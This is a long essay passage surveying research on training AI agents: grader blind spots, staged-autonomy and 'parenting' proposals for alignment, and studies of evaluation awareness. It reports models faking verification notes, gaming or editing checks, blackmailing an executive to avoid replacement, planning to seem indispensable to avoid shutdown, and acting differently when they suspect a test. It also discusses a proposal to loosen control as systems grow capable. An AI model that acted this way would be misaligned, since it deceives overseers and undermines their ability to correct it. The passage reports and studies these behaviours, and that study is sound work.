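In practice, a program has to estimate how hard a task is. In one earlier method, a teacher program generated tasks that one learner failed and a rival learner completed. *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) criticises such methods for relying on indirect signs, and proposes inferring the task's difficulty and the learner's ability directly.

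Language models allow a simpler approach because a model can try the same question many times. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025), a system for training a language model on mathematics problems, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the system drops the question and draws another.

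For a model that makes eight attempts at each task, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chance of passing the task | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

This is a sensible way to use computing time, but it ignores stakes, and the last row of the table shows how that could go wrong. If the agent pays a fraudster once in a thousand attempts, more than 99 per cent of the time the program will discard the task as already learned. By contrast, licensing authorities restricted night driving for teenagers even though most get home safely on any given night.

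Developers can make the scoring reflect how serious a mistake is, for example by deducting a thousand points for paying a fraudster, but somebody has to anticipate the harm and keep the task in use after the agent seems to have mastered it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, which Tzannetos and colleagues cite, describes another approach, in which an automatic instructor steps in when the learner starts to do something dangerous.

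### Mistakes that graders don't see

The main objection to this view is that training corrects only what a grader notices, so the double payments that got past the checking script went uncorrected. Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) argues that training on human ratings shapes a model to produce text that makes graders click the thumbs-up, and the system that does this best may not be one people want.

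Suppose an agent is supposed to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details and leave a note saying it did, but the grader reads only the note. An agent that writes the note without calling gets full marks. DAgger wouldn't help either, because its guarantee compares the learner with the expert. If the expert doesn't check for the call, the learner can match the expert perfectly without ever making it.

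Making more versions and discarding the bad ones does not help either. Suppose that of 100 versions, ten make the call, five fake the note, and the rest fail. Discarding the failures leaves 15 versions, a third of which are dishonest. If the developer makes 100,000 versions in the same way, far more will pass, but about a third of them will still have faked the note.

Defenders can fairly reply that parents have this problem too. Children learn to hide broken vases as well as to stop breaking them, and Pope and Belrose point out that plenty of adults are selfish when they can get away with it. A developer who discovers the fault is also in a far better position to correct it than a parent is. She can compare the notes with the mock phone system's call log, go back to a snapshot from before the habit began, and train again with a better check. A father who learns that his 15-year-old has been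 lying since she was eight can't go back to when she was seven. Pope and Belrose also expect AI to help with this work, so the graders should improve along with the models.

The reply works well for faked phone calls, because a call log exists and somebody will probably think to check it. It is less convincing for work that people can't easily judge. Soares thinks that the more abstract the feedback becomes, the less firmly it ties a model's motives to what its developers intended. A grader can check an invoice in a minute. If the agent writes a five-year plan for the accounts department, the grader can say whether it reads well, but nobody may know whether the plan was good until long after the developer has retired the model.

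## The view that AI should be brought up in stages

If nobody can judge an agent's five-year plan until it is too late, a company could let the agent make such plans only after it has done well at smaller jobs that people can judge. Some researchers would organise an AI system's whole development this way, with its lessons and freedoms growing together as a child's do. The first part of this idea, teaching a machine like a child, is about as old as AI research.

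### A machine with a childhood

Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers could write the program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank pages.

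Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and teach another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing had taught one such machine a few things by reward and punishment, though he didn't consider the experiment a real success. He thought this method could only be part of teaching, because a pupil who gets nothing else learns at most one yes-or-no answer from each reward or punishment. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing it. By the same reckoning, fifty attempts at the mock invoices, each marked pass or fail, give a model at most fifty bits of information, about enough to spell ten random letters. A bookkeeper could explain in one sentence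 why nobody should pay an invoice twice. Because of this limit, Turing also wanted a language in which the teacher could give the machine instructions.

All of this concerned the machine's ability. Turing's teacher teaches the machine but never has to decide whether to trust it with anything. That decision would have been hard, since Turing expected the teacher to know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

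Gopnik's *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* applies the comparison to values. She argues that developers can't simply copy human goals into a machine, because people are bad at knowing their own goals. For example, she wanted to write her column but kept scrolling instead. A really intelligent system would also need to change its goals when the world changed. But people have always had to raise intelligent, independent children who share many of their values and may reject some of them. Parents, grandparents and teachers pass on the values of earlier generations and give children a protected place to try out others.

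On Gopnik's account, some disagreement between children and their parents is a sign that the upbringing worked. Parents whose daughter leaves the family's church may still think they raised her well. But a company whose bookkeeping agent comes to see embezzlement as acceptable will not think it trained the agent well, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to decide which values the AI may revise.

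Gopnik also thinks care differs from a contract. A father looking after a baby has come to count the baby's interests among his own, rather than trading favours with it. She says people will have to care for artificial agents in this way if truly autonomous ones ever emerge. In a 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she treats present AI as a cultural technology rather than an intelligence. Her argument therefore gives developers a reason to study how people raise children, but no strong reason to start raising today's models.

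### Teaching values in stages

In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) objects to teaching a model good behaviour only after pretraining. He compares this to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves, and thinks the model is a worse case because it already knows so much. He expects the good behaviour to be a thin layer over whatever the model learned first.

Minai would instead train an agent in stages of growing complexity and teach it values at every stage, at a level it could use. A toddler learns not to throw tantrums and a puppy learns not to foul the carpet before either can do much worse. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent might learn not to invent a missing figure while it could only add up columns, and learn to move money only later. Minai hopes the agent would absorb these early values so deeply that it would find breaking them intolerable.

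Minai doesn't think this would produce perfect behaviour. The independence and creativity that make an agent useful also make it able to deceive, so he aims for *bounded alignment*, meaning conduct that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect roughly the same of a decent colleague or a trained dog, but the standard allows more failures when an agent makes a million payments. Minai accepts that even deeply taught values may fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

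Minai argues for his proposal without testing it, and it isn't obvious what the stages would be. Children's abilities develop in a fairly predictable order, so parents know which to expect first. A language model may write a fluent essay on honesty before it can count reliably, and it learns both skills from the same text.

Taichiro Endo's *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (2025) reports an experiment based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered invented moral dilemmas. It then read a description of the six stages, judged which stage each answer had reached, and wrote another answer as if it had reached a higher one. Endo trained the model on the improved answers and then trained it to prefer them to the originals.

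A language model graded the trained model's answers as reaching the sixth stage, and developmental psychologists looked over the results. Endo had trained the model on answers written to score well on the same scale he used to test it, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to talk like someone at the sixth stage. People can also learn to talk this way without necessarily behaving any better.

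In another of Endo's examples, he told the model that its own survival came first and asked how it could get rid of human interference. The original GPT-4o proposed controlling information and exploiting people's misconceptions. The trained version promised openness and cooperation, which is plainly better, but it also planned to make people see its existence as "natural and indispensable", an aim that would suit an agent trying to avoid being switched off.

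Neither proposal includes a plan for giving an agent more freedom. Minai and Endo focus on what the learner should become and leave open when to let it work unsupervised.

### Widening what an agent may do

Handing over decisions is central to Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They propose "autonomy-supporting parenting", which has four parts:

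1. People begin by guiding the AI system closely.
2. They gradually transfer decisions to it, starting in limited areas.
3. They keep up the relationship through discussion and negotiation rather than control.
4. They aim for values that the system holds as its own, beyond mere obedience.

Developers would count the system's preferences when they scored its behaviour in training. They would negotiate its written principles with it, whereas Anthropic writes Claude's constitution itself. They would also discuss a planned shutdown with the system rather than announce it. The system would gain influence as it showed it was becoming more cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass unfairly criticise Turing for reducing education to rewards and punishments, a complaint that fits some later methods better. They cite a study in which 340 training examples were enough to remove a model's protections, and take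 this as a sign that values taught in the usual way are only shallowly learned.

Their practical trial comes from Cade, a system of several agents built on a Claude model, which emailed them after they had published an early version of the paper. At first, Cade's operator had to approve everything it did in the outside world. Over about three months, Cade gained permission to send emails, publish its writing and approach people on its own, and the operator moved from approving actions beforehand to checking results afterwards. Cade reports that it and the operator negotiated each step.

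Mossakowski and Grass think Cade's history meets the first three parts of their definition but are unsure about the fourth. They call the case an initial proof of concept. It shows that an operator can widen an agent's permissions this way, but they had no second agent for comparison and relied heavily on Cade's own account, although the operator confirmed the main points. They don't report any mistakes Cade made with its new freedoms or any permissions the operator took back, so it's unclear whether the correction loop worked.

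Cade also keeps a log of occasions when its trained tendency to comply overrides a position it has stated. The log held six cases that Cade did not notice at the time and one in which it noticed and stood firm. Mossakowski and Grass suggest that such a log could measure an agent's strength of character. A safety researcher might worry most about the seventh case, because the agent resisted its training.

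In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo describe an AI agent that earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent first observes an expert, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces drafts that take effect once a person approves them. Finally, it works alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. A person makes the final decision on every promotion from one stage to the next.

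The decision to promote depends on the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct:

ρ = corrected outputs ÷ all outputs in the batch

Every promotion except the first, out of the observing stage, requires ρ to be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the company has a reliable program for scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass its check. Then a person has to authorise the change. Suppose the company reviews payments in batches of 100 and sets the limit at 5 per cent. If the reviewer corrects 12, 9, 7 and then 4 payments in successive batches, the agent meets the requirement for ρ. If ρ later rises too far, or the work becomes too unlike what the agent knows, the system demotes the agent automatically. Similarly, a sensible parent may think for months before giving a child a key, but take it back the same evening something goes wrong.

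Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that had needed no corrections from the start, because zero can't fall. That gap is easy to fix. A more serious one is that ρ counts every correction equally, whatever the stakes. Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary noise doesn't push the agent up and down, but as a result, one ruinous payment in a batch of 100 might not even lead to a demotion.

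Proponents of this view acknowledge another weakness, which is that corrections also become rarer when the reviewer stops paying attention. They recommend planting errors occasionally to see whether the reviewer catches them.

Their small pilot measured the quality of written advice and did not test promotion. Each condition had 40 to 60 prompts, and one AI model wrote the answers while another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the writing model was given an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and returned to 0.957 after a switch of technique. These results suggest that the system can notice and repair a drop in quality, at least as judged by another model, but they don't show that an agent with a falling correction rate is safe to leave unsupervised.

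Some software developers already follow a similar rule informally. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, analysed answers from 331 developers at Microsoft. Seven let AI do more alone once it had proved reliable at a kind of task, and gave it less freedom after a mistake. Three ran it in settings where they could discard its mistakes. Twenty-eight handed over routine work but kept the decisions for themselves, and 35 let AI explore when failure would do little harm. A developer could be counted in more than one group.

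Seven people are about 2 per cent of the sample, but others may well do the same without having mentioned it, because respondents were asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, not how they controlled it. Only about 9 per cent of the 4,000 people invited replied, so the survey shows that the practice exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Choudhuri and colleagues also warn of the "hollow orchestrator", a developer who keeps approving an agent's work after losing the ability to follow it. One participant worried about missing more errors as their own knowledge became outdated. Parents teaching a six-year-old to look after a hamster rarely have this problem, because they don't forget how to do it themselves while the child is learning.

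The four proposals differ in nearly every respect that would matter to a company:

| Proposal | What people hand over, and when | Evidence they require | Who decides | What anyone has tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossakowski and Grass | Decisions, in limited areas first, and a growing say over rules and goals | Signs that the system is becoming more cooperative | People and the AI system, by negotiation | One agent over about three months, without a comparison |
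| Minai | No schedule for autonomy; harder abilities come after values suited to simpler ones | No set test | The developer | Nothing yet |
| Endo | No autonomy | A high stage of moral reasoning in the model's answers | The developer | Answers to dilemmas, and one published example under pressure |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill at a time, from watching to working alone | A low and falling rate of corrections | A person promotes; the system demotes automatically | Quality of answers, but not promotion |

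### Whether a machine can have a childhood

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that how people train a capable AI system matters more than how they design it, and that the job of alignment researchers is basically to be good parents. One objection is that a good upbringing may do nothing for a machine that isn't built to learn from it. Viteri thinks this matters less than people suppose, because minds that work well tend to resemble one another, even in their values. For example, he thinks octopuses would have to cooperate on the scale of a world economy before they could build a modern language model, and would pick up fairly human values along the way.

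Steven Byrnes replied that a family could raise a rock in a loving home and it would just sit there. When Viteri said he was talking about AI, not rocks, Byrnes gave the example of a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then spends the next ten years playing against itself. This program is AI and has the same home as a child would, but it will learn only which chess positions are good.

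Byrnes credits inborn drives here, as he does with kindness. Most children learn to get on with playmates because they already want to play. If programmers have to build that desire into a machine, the machine's design matters after all, and if they leave it out, the machine won't have anything like a childhood.

Viteri accepts that programmers must put something into the system. He thinks they can do so lightly, by shaping how it interacts with its surroundings rather than writing down what is right and wrong. He also considers a chess program a poorer example of AI than GPT-4.

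That last reply is somewhat persuasive, because a language model can follow an explanation of why double payments are wrong and a chess program can't. But Byrnes answers that a model trained only to predict text will produce "I'm hungry" where a person would probably say it, whereas a child says it because she is hungry. An agent that says it regrets a mistake may likewise be producing what a sorry person would say. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning go beyond prediction, so the agent may also have learned to avoid the mistake, but its apology is poor evidence of whether it has.

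The chess program shows that an upbringing can't work on every learner, but some machines might still respond to one. Turing allowed for this when he proposed to experiment with the machine's design as well as its lessons. Minai wants to build in traits that would make an agent easier to teach, though he says researchers still have to work out which traits those should be.

Even Viteri doesn't expect AI to develop good values in time without help. He thinks it will probably become clever before it becomes wise, and could be dangerous long before competition favours kinder systems. He therefore wants researchers to make sure it gains wisdom before power.

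### Loosening control as ability grows

Mossakowski and Grass propose gradually reducing alignment, in the sense of the values and limits people impose on an AI system, as the system becomes more capable. They acknowledge that this reverses the usual advice to tighten control as systems approach human ability.

Their main reply is that control would have to succeed forever, and a single failure could be catastrophic. They think AI systems will eventually be clever enough to escape, and that a system that people treat as an opponent is more likely to behave like one. If people hand over freedom in stages, the early failures should happen while the system is still weak enough for people to recover. A system that had made good values its own would keep them even after people could no longer enforce them.

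Early failures would do little harm under tight control too, so that part of the reply doesn't favour either side. The difficulty comes in the last stages, when the system is most capable and people have given up most of their power to correct it. The evidence against control also makes staged trust harder. Mossakowski and Grass cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they believed someone was monitoring them, and a model like that could cooperate at every stage without being trustworthy.

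They predict that systems brought up their way will cheat and deceive less, and will make better decisions in situations that neither their training nor their written rules cover. These results would support the approach, but nobody has yet compared Cade with an ordinary agent on any of them. For now, they describe the approach as a bet, and accept that the values an AI system develops for itself may not suit people. In that case, they hope that human creativity would still surprise the system and so give it a reason to cooperate, though it is doubtful that surprise would be enough.

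A company can give an agent more freedom without giving up control. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent in the top tier makes payments without asking, but the company can still take that permission away, and the agent has no say. Similarly, parents can stop checking the hamster's water bottle and still keep their authority at home. Someone who rejects negotiation with AI can therefore still accept promoting an agent one skill at a time. The scheme does not address the larger dispute, because it assumes that the company will always be able to demote the agent.

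### The cost of a slow upbringing

Turing assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child. No company could spend fifteen years on a model that it may retire after one year, and even Cade's three months would take a quarter of that year.

Mark Stefik and Robert Price favour AI that starts with a few inborn abilities and learns the rest by acting in the world, as babies do. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2024), they acknowledged that no such system had yet surpassed the abilities of a baby, while developers who aimed straight for adult skills already had products to sell. They described those developers as racing to release systems, and wrote that some entrepreneurs didn't welcome caution because it could mean delay.

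How much delay the stages cause depends on when they come. Minai would have developers rebuild training from the beginning, which would be slow and might produce a less capable model at first. Weber and Taneja would add the stages to a finished model when a company deploys it. They argue that this would speed up adoption, since companies hold back from using agents mainly because they lack a good way to supervise them. Weber and Taneja have a stake in this view, but it is reasonable in the case of a bank that won't give an agent access to its accounts without a record of who approved what.

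Mossakowski and Grass admit that they don't know how many developers would adopt their approach. They say that each one that does improves the chances of lasting cooperation, but this doesn't help a developer whose rival hasn't adopted it. The Digital Apprentice has the same problem on a smaller scale. In its early tiers, a person has to read everything the agent produces, so a company that follows the rules pays a bookkeeper to check every payment while its competitor already lets the agent work without review.

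## Whether conduct in practice carries over to real use

A company that stops reviewing its bookkeeping agent's payments is relying on the agent to treat the real accounts as it treated the mock ones. Learner drivers give some reason to doubt that it will, since a good record with a supervisor was a poor predictor of how they drove in their first months alone. A more specific worry with AI is that a model may recognise that it is in a practice setting and behave differently because of it.

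Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This recognition is a problem only when it changes what the model does. A bookkeeper who realises that the auditor has planted a false invoice may still handle it as she would any other.

Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised payment in 1 per cent of the jobs it takes to be tests and 10 per cent of those it takes to be real. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real jobs for tests.

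Failure rate in tests: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

Failure rate at work: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

The agent looks more than three times as safe in tests as it is in real use. If a later version recognised 99 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate would fall to about 1.1 per cent, even though it behaved no better in real use. But if the agent failed equally often whether or not it thought it was being tested, the results would be accurate even if it recognised every test. Developers therefore need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

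### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Researchers can find out whether a model has recognised a test by asking it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the output would go to a user or to a grader. A record's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

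They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

The differences between models are less reliable than the overall result. Questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another, and all the models judged text written by Claude to be more like real use than text written by GPT or Gemini. Asking may also overstate what a model notices while working, because the question itself raises the subject.

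The commonest method is to search the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, for remarks that it may be in a test. This has the opposite fault, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models:

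| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who had only read the reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

Researchers can also look for signs that a model recognises a test in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In every model, they found a pattern that separated tests from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But the pattern was hardly related to what the models wrote. On a test of honesty, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness that it was being tested.

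Donnelly and colleagues checked whether such methods can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. To have something to check the methods against, they trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted the symbol. The symbol was also an imperfect sign of recognition, since it appeared on nearly all the questions from one multiple-choice exam but on almost none of the scenarios that gave an agent a chance to misbehave.

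### How often recent models recognise tests

The newest models seem to recognise tests more often, though the figures vary a great deal with the method. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to judge whether treating a situation as a test had affected a substantive choice. It found good evidence of this in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

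As cheema complains, the card gives little detail about how the choices changed. A model that suspects it is being tested might take more care, or less because nothing real is at risk. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's other results make Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. His *Gemini 4 Argon* also describes a large increase in evaluation awareness in Google's latest model, with mixed evidence about how much it matters.

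Other figures are much lower. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned it less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition. Both figures count only what the models wrote, so the models may have recognised tests considerably more often than they mentioned them.

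*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models respond more to whether the task is plausible than to whether the setting is realistic. A mock bank portal with the right logo may not help much if no company would give the job to a bookkeeper.

Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator once declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That decision seems reasonable, but it leaves the developer without a verdict on the kind of model that most needs one.

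### What models do when they suspect a test

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment is probably the best-known evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. Models worked as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and found information it could use to blackmail him. One model chose blackmail far more often when it had said in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it had said it was a test.

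This comparison is alarming, but a model's stated belief is weak evidence of what it actually believed. It may recognise a test without saying so, or call a situation real without having considered the question. The beliefs were also not randomly assigned. When the model notices that the incriminating email is suspiciously convenient, it may also be thinking more carefully about everything, including whether blackmail is wrong. The same problem affects the studies that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites, in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got better safety scores.

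A better experiment changes only what the model believes. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of models whose own values quietly bias their answers, added a note saying that the task was an evaluation. Almost all the models then mentioned testing more often and gave less biased answers, and Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost disappeared.

Anthropic tried the reverse on Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Such an intervention can also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

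For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to hide actions from the people they work for. The training reduced these covert actions in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests rather than better values. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers also changed how often the models acted covertly by editing their reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues mention a study of models with public weights in which similar edits made little difference to the answers.

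More recently, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a test using a programming task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

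These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They suggest how good conduct might fail to carry over. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the planted temptations peralice tried, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a faulty grader, and it sometimes misdescribed what its own code did. It may have learned to avoid obvious traps without becoming much more honest.

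Mowshowitz quotes similar reasoning from Gemini 4 Argon. The model decided not to sabotage a piece of software because it would then become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason would no longer apply if the model thought no researcher was watching.

### Models that do worse in tests

In all these examples, tests gave too favourable a picture of how models behave in real use. But in the largest direct comparison with real use, all six OpenAI models studied did worse in the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how the models responded to warnings they came across during a task in a safety test with how they responded at similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

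Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real cases. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

The model's success depended most on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In the second case, it presumably mistook a genuine warning for one of the planted instructions.

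Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports a related effect in the model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests in a safety test 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the test as a test of ability rather than of safety.

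Hsu and Arnesen studied just six models from one company and could only roughly match tests to real cases. Still, their result rules out a simple correction, such as assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests. The size and even the direction of the error depend on what the model guesses, and the next model may guess differently.

The models also sometimes thought real work was a test, which is worrying. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An agent that mistakes the company's bank for a mock one could therefore be careless with real money. In several incidents in 2026, models that were supposedly confined to tests got into real organisations' systems.

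*A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that distribution shift can also make a test misleading, even when the model believes the test is real. For example, an agent that has practised only on invoices from people may respond differently when another company's AI agent sends one and argues about the price.

### When practice teaches the wrong lesson

Practice helps create a model's tendencies as well as test them, and in November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that it can create tendencies nobody intended. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training by passing the automatic checks without doing the work properly. It then behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming.

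Anthropic found that it could reduce this spread by changing the training instructions to present the cheating as acceptable in that setting. This probably works because what the model learns from cheating depends on what cheating means in context.

A bookkeeping agent might discover that it can edit the script that checks its totals. If it was told to keep accurate books, a high score for the edit rewards it for deceiving the people who instructed it, but if it was told to make the script report a pass by any available means, the edit follows its instructions. Children can likewise learn to bluff at cards without becoming liars, because all the players have agreed to the bluffing.

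The remedy works only where developers suspect cheating is possible, and the agent may still edit the script. The experiment also shows that cheating can lead to other bad conduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

Carry-over from practice to real use makes the phrase "cheap mistakes" harder to apply to AI. When an agent edits the checking script in a simulation, nobody loses money, so the stakes look as low as they can be. But if the grader rewards the edit, every released copy of the agent may have learned to do such things. Most parents would worry if their daughter took a pound from her mother's purse and got away with it, even though the loss was only a pound. A mistake in practice does little harm if someone notices and corrects it, but if the score rewards it, the harm depends on where else the agent applies what it learned.

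Training can also make a model more aware of tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated about 20 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent later. They also cite work in which OpenAI's o3, after reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities, began to reason about how it was being graded. Heidari and colleagues found that the Olmo models they examined already distinguished internally between tests and real conversations after pretraining, and that fine-tuning on examples strengthened this distinction.

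This complicates Pope and Belrose's argument that developers can correct a model far more often than parents can correct a child. Each correction also shows the model what a training environment looks like, so a million corrections may improve its habits but also give it more chances to learn when it is likely being graded. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* suggests limiting how much information about evaluations a model meets in training. It would be easier to limit written descriptions of tests than exposure to the training environments themselves.

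A model's rate of cheating can differ greatly from one set of tests to another. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited weaknesses in the grading 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. On peralice's own set of tasks, the rate for Opus 5.5 was about 30 per cent, roughly seven times Gray Swan's figure. Both sets of tasks may be sound, but a company can't use either to determine how often Opus 5.5 would cheat in its accounts department.

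### Forecasts from real conversations

The best evidence that practice can predict real use comes from practice built out of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they developed at OpenAI:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and remove information that identifies the users.
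2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and count the known kinds.
4. Use these rates as a forecast, then count again in the same way after release.

They tried it on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The method largely avoided the problem of recognition. Here are their results for GPT-5.2, with two sets of alignment tests and one standard programming test for comparison:

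| Setting | Classified as a test when a separate copy was asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning considered how it was being overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

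The forecasts were fairly good. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

For GPT-5.4, however, the new method was no more accurate overall than the simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, so that assumption was often close. The new method did better on most of the rates that had changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

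The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without these differences, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

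Agents are harder to simulate than conversations, because they change files and send requests whose results depend on the outside world. Williams and colleagues used another model to generate these results, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. They asked GPT-5.4 to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants realistic practice for a bookkeeping agent, but Infobae reports a warning from OpenAI that the next generation of models may recognise as artificial an environment that the current one finds realistic.

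On stakes, the method has the same limits as any clean record. A simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million, and the old conversations show only what the old model could do. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't count as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

Their work therefore supports a modest version of the claim that conduct carries over. A developer can often predict how a new model will behave in jobs similar to those the last one did, much as parents who have seen a child care for one hamster can predict how the child will care for a second. This supports Barak's case that people can learn from each release in time for the next, provided the steps are small. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about a step to powers that no earlier system had.

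### What would settle the question

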